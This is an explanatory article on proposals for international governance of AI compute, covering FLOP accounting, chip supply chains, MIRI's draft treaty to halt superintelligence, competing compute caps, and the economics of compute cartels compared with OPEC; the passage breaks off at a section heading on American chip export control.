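# International governance of AI compute and proposals to share its proceeds

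## What is AI compute, and why might states govern it together?

AI compute is the processing power that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence. It comes from specialised chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. Under international governance of compute, states would agree on rules for how much of this hardware anyone may own, what owners may do with it, or who receives the money it earns. Researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties, supply cartels, shared AI projects and tradable permits. Under some of these proposals, the proceeds would go to the citizens of one country or of the whole world. As of December 2026 no such treaty exists, and talks between governments have not got as far as limits on compute.

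### Training, running and counting

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers process huge amounts of data and adjust the weights until the model performs well. The developer then deploys the model, and each user request triggers a new calculation with the finished weights, a process called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development, while in deployment many copies of one model can run at once. Regulators can apply a rule on training to a few very large projects before their models exist, but they have to enforce a rule on inference wherever copies of the weights end up.

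Both kinds of work consist of simple arithmetic in enormous quantity. One addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Total FLOP gives the size of a training run and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) the speed of hardware, much as kilometres measure a journey and kilometres per hour a car. The two connect like this:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

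Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI. It peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If a run used 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds (both round numbers, for illustration), it would take 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000, or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

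A developer with a tenth of the chips could reach the same total in 1,000 days. So a limit on total FLOP restricts the size of a training run, while a limit on FLOP/s restricts how quickly anyone can finish one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce compute agreements, points out that drafters could use either limit. Developers have so far increased every term of the formula. One estimate in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 33% to longer runs and 27% to faster chips.

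Chips work faster on shorter, less exact numbers, and halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same hardware running for the same 100 days at the same utilisation would perform nearly 7 × 10²⁶ operations. A FLOP threshold that does not specify the type of operation is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two or more.

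To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so Epoch AI counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This unit is based on chip specifications and has become misleading, particularly for inference. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips have faster memory and faster links to one another, which matter a great deal when a model has to keep track of a long task. Li's measure is also calculated from hardware, and Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half the calculated throughput when tested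 on one actual model, according to a Russian trade-press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Even so, a limit set in H100-equivalents would probably miss much of the growth in what the hardware can do.

### A supply chain with few suppliers

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips. Most designers have their chips made by TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which fabricates nearly all of the world's leading AI chips. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest features, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. The most expensive component of the finished chip is its high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The memory makers ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a step called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap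 and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield.

Output grows only as fast as the slowest of these steps. Epoch AI judges that memory was perhaps the tightest in late 2025, and the shortage also raised prices for phones, cars and game consoles. Huawei is the main exception to the pattern. It builds its Ascend chips through a separate supply chain because US export controls cut it off from TSMC. Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. The gap is wider in computing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026.

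Even where a few firms dominate part of the AI supply chain, their home governments do not necessarily control it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and separates the positions a country's companies hold from the activity on its soil. Swiss companies hold nine positions, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four, including the assembly and testing of chips. Neither kind of connection by itself gives a government control. To use a chokepoint, a state needs law that reaches the firm or the factory, and for many links in the chain the two are in different countries.

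### Who has the compute

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Most of it is in the United States, which has received 72% of AI compute since 2022, according to Epoch AI's estimates from customs records and production data. About 10% has gone to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to a report based on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are slower. India, which has more people than either country, has 1.6% of the world's compute, according to a Hindi-language explainer from the news outlet ABP Live.

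Ownership of AI compute is about as lopsided as its location. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google owned the most. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The owners of AI compute are often not its users, however. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies, and American firms commonly build data centres abroad, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Chinese firms also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts rented chips at two-fifths of China's AI compute. This is partly why nobody knows China's total precisely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one based on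 the supply of chips and one on the needs of Chinese models, both near 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but it expresses confidence in that figure only to within an order of magnitude. An agreement that allotted compute by country would first have to settle whether chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia, for example, count towards China, Malaysia or the owner's home state.

These totals go out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) calculates that chipmakers' quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 they grew roughly sixfold.

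### Why compute looks easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and eighteen co-authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes made the case for governing AI through its hardware that later proposals cite, though they credit Tim Hwang with an early version in 2018. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost and without depriving others of them. Compute, however, comes from chips, which are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues name four properties of chips that follow from this or from how firms make them.

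Compute is detectable, because large-scale work needs thousands of chips in one place and a lot of electricity. At about 1,000 watts each, 100,000 chips draw 100 megawatts, and the rest of the data centre roughly doubles that. Compute is excludable because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip, whereas nobody can recall an algorithm once it is published. It is also quantifiable, since operators can measure and report chips and operations, and its supply is concentrated in the few firms above. The argument is that these properties let a regulator see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the compute to build it, and enforce rules by withholding that compute.

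The point about concentrated supply has held up best since 2024. Fast growth even makes that concentration more useful for governing compute, at least for a while. If capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, chips from that year make up about three-fifths of the total. A registry that had recorded every new chip since mid-2025, but no older ones, would already cover most of the world's compute.

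Efforts to keep AI chips out of a country only partly work. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. Public records of chip ownership are also incomplete. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, public sources link 15.7 million to a named owner, and locating the rest is harder still. An inspectorate with legal powers would do better than researchers with public records, but it would start with a similar gap.

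More seriously, compute may become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues themselves warned that better algorithms would get more from the same chips, and that small specialised models could be dangerous even with little compute. In a recent example from Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly published model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (weights). This is limited evidence, because parameter count doesn't measure training compute and the comparison covers only some benchmarks. Still, a compute threshold that covers every dangerous model in one year may miss some a few years later, and lowering it brings many more actors under the rule.

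### Limiting danger and sharing gains

People who want states to govern compute jointly tend to want either to limit danger or to share gains. Some want to slow or stop the training of systems that could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. Others want to share the gains because compute and the income from it are becoming concentrated in a few companies and mostly in one country. Sastry and colleagues include both changing the overall pace of AI progress and redistributing AI across and within countries among the possible uses of compute policy.

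States have reason to act together whether they want to restrain AI development or share its proceeds. A government that restrains only its own developers slows them down while foreign ones carry on. The United States could restrain most of the world's compute by itself, but it would give up its lead by doing so. It also depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory to control future chip production. Sharing requires cooperation because a country without chips or AI companies has nothing to tax.

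The two aims can help each other, since a state with little compute has more reason to sign a limit if it receives part of the proceeds. They can also conflict, because a limit strict enough for safety may reduce the proceeds. Suppose, as an invented example, that when Q units of computing capacity are in use, buyers will pay 100 − Q for each, and that a unit costs 20 to supply. With no limit, competing firms add capacity until the price falls to 20, at 80 units, and nobody earns anything above cost. If states cap the total at 40 units, the price rises to 60. Each unit then earns 40 above cost, or 1,600 in all, which economists call scarcity rent. If safety requires a cap of 10, the price rises to 90, but the total rent falls to 700.

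A limit can therefore create income to share, but if it is tight enough, most of that income disappears. The most profitable cap may not be a safe one, and it changes with demand. If demand grows until buyers will pay 180 − Q, rent is highest at 80 units, and everyone who receives a payment from it has a reason to ask for a looser cap than before. The conflict between income and safety is sharper for a fund that holds shares in AI companies or is funded by a tax on their revenue. Such a fund generally gains when the industry expands, so a pause would reduce its beneficiaries' income. Sharing the chips themselves would make inspection harder, because each new country that hosts a large data centre is another place to check.

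Proposals differ in which aim they put first. A treaty limit bans training runs or hardware holdings above an agreed size. A compute cartel is a group of states or firms that jointly restricts the supply of chips or computing capacity, whether for safety, profit or both. In a shared project, several states pool their chips and money to build advanced AI together and divide control of the result. A permit market fixes the total amount of capacity and lets holders trade licences to install or run parts of it. The licence price reflects the scarcity rent, which a government can collect by selling the licences. A citizens' dividend is a regular, equal payment to every citizen from a common source of revenue. That revenue could come from licence sales, but it could also come from a tax or a public fund without any limit on compute.

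## What would a treaty limiting compute require?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Each of the draft's fifteen articles has a commentary on its reasons and precedents. The treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, until people know how to build it safely. The drafters think learning to do so could take decades. They call their numbers best guesses and say that governments do not yet have the will to sign anything like it.

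Under the draft, developers would have to stop training larger models, but everyone could keep using existing ones. Much of the rest of the draft follows from that choice, because if the chips stay in service, other governments need to know where they are and what they are computing.

### A council of two governments

Article I commits each member not to develop superintelligence and not to allow work that materially advances towards it. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run would produce such a system, so Article II creates a presumption that any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. The definitions require developers to count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot halve a run's counted compute by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

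Article III gives control to the United States and China, the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Either country can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. The head of that body can change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Other states have little say. They can recommend amendments, but the Council can ignore them. Under Article XIV, the Council's own amendments take effect as soon as its members agree.

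An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about AI and extinction, had a more conventional fifteen-seat council that took most decisions by majority. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that the United States and China lead in AI and that a treaty with few decision-makers can adapt faster. A smaller council would probably make a deal between the two countries easier. But the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies make the lithography machines and much of the memory, would have to enforce controls on which they had no vote unless the two founders admitted them.

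Taiwan is harder to include, given its disputed status and its share of chip production. The drafters cite nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Limits on training and hardware

Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and it cannot start until an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, have agreed in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Under the earlier version, developers could normally start if the agency had not replied within 30 days.

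The limit for post-training is lower, at 10²³ FLOP. Post-training is the further training a developer gives a finished model to improve its reasoning or its skill at particular tasks. This limit is aimed at models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot recall those weights, but it can stop people from using large amounts of compute to improve them.

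The main ban would start at a level of compute that is very low by industry standards. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost around a million dollars. Under its assumptions, 100,000 H100s would finish such a run in under three hours, and 16 H100s would take two years.

That last figure is part of the reason for the hardware rule in Article V. Anyone who has more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, or linked by a fast network, must keep them in a registered facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Members must register each cluster's location, chip types and connections, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days'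 notice before moving any chips.

The draft gives two timetables for this work. Article V allows 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster. An appendix starts with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and reaches those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the smallest. The slower timetable is more plausible, because MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s.

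Article VI extends the tracking to new chips, from the factory to the data centre. Any plant that inspectors cannot track must stop production, and the Council may also cap annual world output, so that no member can stockpile hardware and then leave the treaty. Article VII requires continuous checks on what the registered chips are doing. If inspectors cannot tell, the operator must switch the chips off.

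### Limits on research

Articles VIII and IX go beyond compute and are probably the most contentious part of the draft. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers research on spreading a training run over many small sites, designing more efficient AI chips and improving how they are manufactured. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for specific tasks would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

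To check compliance, Article IX provides for interviews with researchers by American and Chinese officials, monitoring of where researchers work, and resident auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Governments could plausibly track that many people, but it would be much harder to track the roughly 70,000 who attend the top AI conferences, or the millions who know the basics.

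### Cheats, non-members and leavers

Article X relies on national intelligence agencies, whistleblowers (to whom members must offer asylum) and inspections at 24 hours' notice. These inspections need the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block one at its own sites. In the earlier version, a majority of the fifteen Council members could order an inspection. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two powers to rely heavily on its own intelligence anyway, but the veto lets each block formal inspections in the case that would worry the other most. Under Article XI, an accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.

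States outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and members could also stop them from renting chips remotely. The drafters want the halt to apply worldwide because they expect a partial one to fail. They think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they think developers in some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

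Article XII therefore lets members sabotage, seize or bomb the AI hardware of any state if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence, but only as a last resort, and after sanctions if there is time. Members agree beforehand not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression, but a non-member has not agreed to this and would presumably see an attack on its data centres as an act of war.

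Article XIII lets the technical body test the models that developers train under supervision, to check whether the thresholds still make sense, and Article XIV adds a review conference every three years. Under Article XV, a member can leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable all its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. For the United States or China, that would mean giving up much of an industry, and it is hard to see how the other members could force either of them to do it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem. North Korea left the NPT to build nuclear weapons, and sanctions did not stop it. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters, but leave them out of the draft.

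Much of this has some precedent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what its members already had, and they scrapped dozens of warships to comply. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher cites the NPT, the bans on biological and chemical weapons and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but warns against concluding that a treaty on AI would be routine. Deleting a model's weights would be harder to verify than scrapping a ship in front of witnesses, because nobody can show that no copy survives.

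### Adoption in stages

Because states are unlikely to accept all this at once, an appendix sketches a gradual route. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. Both countries would also begin to track chips. Next, they would set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance. In the third stage, they would negotiate the ban on training and test ways to verify it, and the full agreement would follow in the fourth. In the last two stages, researchers would solve the safety problems, and the world would then build superintelligence using those solutions.

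The drafters call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. It resembles how arms control has usually developed, and the early steps would be useful on their own. But MIRI chose its thresholds assuming the agreement would take effect within one or two years, and one year has already passed.

### Why the proposed caps differ a thousandfold

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four give figures. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that governments cap both the size of AI systems and the speed at which they run. Two others are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The figures below for these two come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison.

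| Proposal | Ban on training above | Oversight of training from | Post-training | Ban on speed above | Oversight of hardware from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (approval and monitoring) | Ban above 10²³ FLOP | None | 16 H100s, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Licence for changes that raise capability | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
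| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (registration) | Counts towards the total | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

At the H100's 16-bit speed, Miotti's ban corresponds to about 10,000 chips working on one system, and Aguirre's to about 100,000.

By 2025, some well-known models had already used more training compute than the strictest cap allows. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Developers publish little about how they train their best models, so estimates for 2026 are better based on hardware. The earlier example of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days comes to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 350 times the cap in Scher's draft and 35 times Al Ramiah's, but about a third of the other two caps. In the same 100 days, 100,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips using 8-bit arithmetic would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, which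 exceeds every cap in the table. Those chips would make up little more than 1% of the world's AI compute. When Aguirre proposed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2025, no developer had trained a model that large, but by late 2026 a big company could.

The gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ comes mostly from what each author expects the cap to do. Aguirre treats it as a backstop against superintelligence. Below it, developers would need licences for risky systems and would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even when nobody can show negligence. Aguirre accepts that a cap this high would probably not prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society, and relies on the other rules to address that danger. Scher and colleagues rely much more on the cap itself. MIRI argues for 10²⁴ on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, that the best models may already be close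 to dangerous abilities, and that algorithms will improve before any treaty takes effect. MIRI admits that a threshold set too low would waste a lot of value.

Existing research does not establish whether the limit should be 10²⁴, 10²⁷ or something in between, so the choice depends mainly on how much risk a government will accept. Developers use scaling laws, formulas that predict how much better a model will get at predicting text as its training compute grows. But as MIRI points out, these formulas assume fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, and a better score at predicting text does not translate directly into an ability such as designing a weapon.

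### How better algorithms loosen a fixed cap

Whatever number states choose, it means less each year. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a developer who stays exactly at the cap C can achieve after t years what would once have taken

effective compute = C × gᵗ

Scher and colleagues use g = 3, from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, after five years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest proposed, would permit models as capable as those that would have needed 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start (3⁵ = 243). After a little over six years, it would permit what a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest proposed, would have allowed in the first year.

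The true rate may well be higher. MIRI writes that more recent data appear to show a much faster trend, but it gives no number. If g were 5, the same cap would be equivalent to one of 3 × 10²⁷ after five years. If g were 10, the cap would loosen a thousandfold in three years. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same study by Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A treaty body might get no warning of the next such advance.

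The formula covers only the efficiency of training. Developers can also improve a finished model with a small amount of post-training, or get better answers by letting it reason for longer before it replies. MIRI lists the effects of both among the things researchers understand poorly. Scher's draft limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, but better methods would get more out of that allowance too. The draft doesn't limit how long an existing model may reason, and its definition of training methods leaves out prompting, the wording of users' instructions to a model. Testers under Article XIII would watch for such sudden gains, but the model would already be in use by then.

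In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought this gap tolerable, because it was not obvious that existing models could do much to help build superintelligence. That judgement is now harder to defend, because AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies, and the draft would let those companies keep running the models that do it. Article VIII would make much of that research illegal, but inspectors would have to distinguish AI systems that are improving training methods from those writing ordinary software. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that policing the use of models would take more invasive measures than policing their training, and that the task gets harder the longer states wait.

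Aguirre's scheme deals with this more directly. The cap of 10²⁷ FLOP applies to everything that went into an AI system's output: training, fine-tuning, the reasoning behind the answer and the training of any other model that supplied data. A model that took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would have 10²⁶ left for reasoning, enough for just under twelve days at the maximum speed. A developer also could not hide a large model's compute by using its answers to train a small one. The scheme requires a lot of bookkeeping, because someone has to trace every computation that could have affected the result, back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input. The cap still counts operations, so better algorithms loosen it too.

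### Lower caps, restricted research and what they cost

These writers all recognize that a fixed cap will not last. The simplest remedy is to lower it over time, and both Scher's and Aguirre's schemes give an international body the power to do so. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (g = 3), a cap that began at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years to hold the permitted capability constant. That is lower than even the threshold at which monitoring of training begins under Scher's draft. Sixteen H100s could exceed the lowered cap in three days, and a single H100 could do so in about seven weeks.

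The hardware limit would have to fall too, and at the same rate it would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one within three years. Faster chips add to the problem because, as Aguirre notes, a given limit on speed then covers smaller and smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, the first part of enforcement to fail is finding hidden facilities. If the trend continued long enough, governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider perhaps impossible and certainly wrong.

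The draft therefore limits research in order to reduce g itself. If the limits brought g down from 3 to 1.2, a cap of 10²⁴ would be equivalent to 2.5 × 10²⁴ after five years instead of 2.4 × 10²⁶, and states could leave the cap unchanged for a long time. By the draft's reasoning, the limits on research are close to indispensable, because a treaty that capped only compute would work for some years and then need either drastic tightening or replacement.

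It is very uncertain whether a ban could achieve that. Large projects need many people and many chips, so intelligence agencies would have a fair chance of noticing them. The drafters admit that a few researchers working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be far harder to find. They also say that most researchers want legal, respectable jobs, so a ban on funding and publication would slow the field even without perfect enforcement. That seems right for academic work but is less convincing for a secret state programme, because its staff would have jobs that their own government considered legal and respectable.

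The treaty would intrude severely on science. Foreign officials would question researchers about their work, governments would track where they worked, and universities could not teach some topics. In the United States, the closest precedent is the rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 that certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates free speech. A 1979 case over a publication's plan to print the secret of the hydrogen bomb might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

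Scher and colleagues hope the treaty would do negligible damage outside AI. Its ban on better ways of making AI chips makes this doubtful, because the same factories and some of the same processes produce chips for phones. The distinction between general and specialised AI could also be hard to enforce, because a better method for training a model on protein data may work on text too.

The other large drawback is that people would go without some of AI's benefits. Aguirre thinks they would lose surprisingly little, since specialised systems can do much of what people want from AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would come later and considers this a real loss. The loss would be greater under Scher's cap, which is a thousand times lower, although that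 draft allows exemptions for medical and other safe uses. Scher and colleagues also list losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead in AI, and the risks that inspectors leak secrets and that governments abuse their new powers.

They accept these costs because they think even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, but nuclear power is strictly regulated to prevent far smaller risks. Whether a halt is justified also depends on how long it would last. Some researchers expect AI systems to do most of the safety research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that an AI system able to solve the safety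 problem might already be too dangerous to trust with it. That concern could justify a halt of decades, but most of that time would be wasted if a short pause were enough.

### Should an international consortium be exempt?

Some supporters of a cap would let one organisation exceed it. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would develop advanced AI on behalf of many states while everyone else stayed below the limit. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across all kinds of mental work.) According to Aguirre, *A Narrow Path* would also send all frontier development through a single international body. Aguirre would support that plan too, but thinks it needs even more political will than a cap that national governments enforce.

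The case for an exemption is that a project without rivals can work carefully and stop when a test goes badly, because no competitor will overtake it in the meantime. The exemption could also give states some of the benefits that the cap would deny them, which may make them more willing to sign.

Opponents of exempting a consortium answer that the cap exists because nobody knows how to control systems above it, and that a system that escapes control is equally dangerous whoever built it. If training above the cap is safe enough for a consortium, governments will want to do it for their own important purposes, and if it is unsafe, the consortium should not do it either. An exemption would also weaken the public argument for a ban, because a rule that applies to everyone is easier to defend than one that exempts the people who made it.

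This objection assumes that the cap sharply separates safe training runs from unsafe ones, which nobody claims. Some runs above the cap might be safe with months of testing and very tight security but reckless in the middle of a race, so for those runs it matters who does the training and under what conditions. But if developers don't know which precautions would work, the lack of competition only gives them time to look for some. This reasoning supports exempting small, gradual steps above the cap much more strongly than exempting an attempt at superintelligence.

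Scher's draft takes a middle position. It allows activities such as safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision if neither the United States nor China objects, but it gives no organisation a standing exemption. It mentions a cautious, globally monitored development project only as one of the conditions that states might set for lifting the restrictions, alongside years of proven success in making AI systems do what people intend.

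## How would a compute cartel or a shared AI project work?

Scher's treaty would limit AI by banning large training runs. A compute cartel would instead restrict the supply of chips, and its members would keep the extra income from higher prices. That income would give states a reason to join, which a ban lacks, but it would also give each member a reason to cheat.

### Why cartel members cheat

In the invented market from earlier, the price is 100 − Q, a unit costs 20 and competing suppliers provide 80 units. If two states control all the supply and agree to provide 20 units each, the price is 60 and each state earns 20 × (60 − 20) = 800. This total of 40 units maximizes their combined profit.

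But either state can earn more by cheating. If one raises its output to 30 while the other stays at 20, the price falls to 50. The cheat earns 30 × 30 = 900, while the other state earns only 20 × 30 = 600.

Whether the deal lasts depends on what happens next. Suppose the loyal state abandons the deal for good once it notices, and from then on each state picks the output that earns it most, given the other's. Each then supplies about 26.7 units and earns about 711. So cheating brings 900 once and 711 in every later period, while loyalty brings 800 every time. Economists use the discount factor δ for what one unit of next period's income is worth today. Loyalty pays if

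800/(1 − δ) ≥ 900 + 711 × δ/(1 − δ)

which works out at δ ≥ 9/17, or about 0.53.

Low interest rates alone don't ensure that states meet this condition, because δ also has to cover the chance that the deal collapses anyway, and a "period" lasts as long as it takes to notice the cheating. A government that borrows at 5% a year should value next year's income at about 0.95 of this year's. If each state also sees a 15% chance every year that the arrangement will end for other reasons, its yearly δ drops to about 0.81. If cheating takes four years to discover, δ for the whole period is about 0.43, and cheating becomes more profitable than complying. In AI, 15% doesn't seem high, because a state might expect a rival to build something decisive within a few years.

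A cartel is harder to sustain with more members, because a member with a smaller share loses less when the price falls. The discount factor δ has to be at least 0.64 with five equal members and at least 0.75 with ten.

Suppliers outside the cartel can also reduce its income. A supplier whose chips cost it 50 per unit could sell nothing when the price was 20, but it makes a profit at 60. If it provides 10 units, the two members do best by cutting their own total to 35. The price then falls to 55, and their joint income falls from 1,600 to 1,225.

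### What happened to OPEC's quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has set production quotas for its members since 1982, with discouraging results. Between then and 2009, OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time, and the nine main members exceeded theirs by about 10% on average. Changes in quotas explained less than 2% of the monthly changes in output. After allowing for wars, investment risk and the size of reserves, members pumped oil at about the same rate as comparable countries outside OPEC.

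The Council on Foreign Relations' *OPEC paper tiger new study says yes* objects that OPEC may set quotas expecting members to cheat, so overproduction alone proves little. That's fair, but it doesn't explain why output barely responded when the quotas changed. Saudi Arabia probably has some market power on its own, but OPEC seems to have approved roughly what the other members would have produced anyway.

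An oil cartel may even be easier to sustain than a compute cartel. In *The Incentive to Cheat*, Griffin and Xiong calculated what OPEC members stood to gain from different strategies and concluded that Saudi Arabia does best to punish cheats whatever the others do, and that limited reserves substantially weaken the temptation to cheat. A country can leave oil in the ground and sell it next decade, but an idle AI chip loses most of its value within a few years, so a member that holds back computing capacity gives up the income for good.

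Both cheating and new capacity strained OPEC in 2026. In January, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Oman and the United Arab Emirates promised cuts to make up for two years of overproduction, according to *Four Opec+ producers plan to triple compensation cuts by June* (Gnana, 2026). The Emirates then left OPEC on 1 May. Investment had raised the country's capacity by nearly 40% in six years, to 4.85 million barrels a day, while its quota was 3.4 million, according to The National's *No more quotas* (2026). War had closed the Strait of Hormuz at the time, so the country lost little by leaving. By September it was pumping 470,000 barrels a day more than its old quota would have allowed, according to EconoTimes' *UAE September Crude Output Topped Hypothetical OPEC+ Quota by 470,000 Bpd* (2026), although its state oil company disputes the account.

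If 40% growth in six years could break up a quota system, compute quotas would be much harder to manage, because chipmakers' sales of computing power grow about 2.5-fold a year. Members would have to renegotiate their shares almost constantly, and the fastest-growing member would want to leave.

### American control of chip exports

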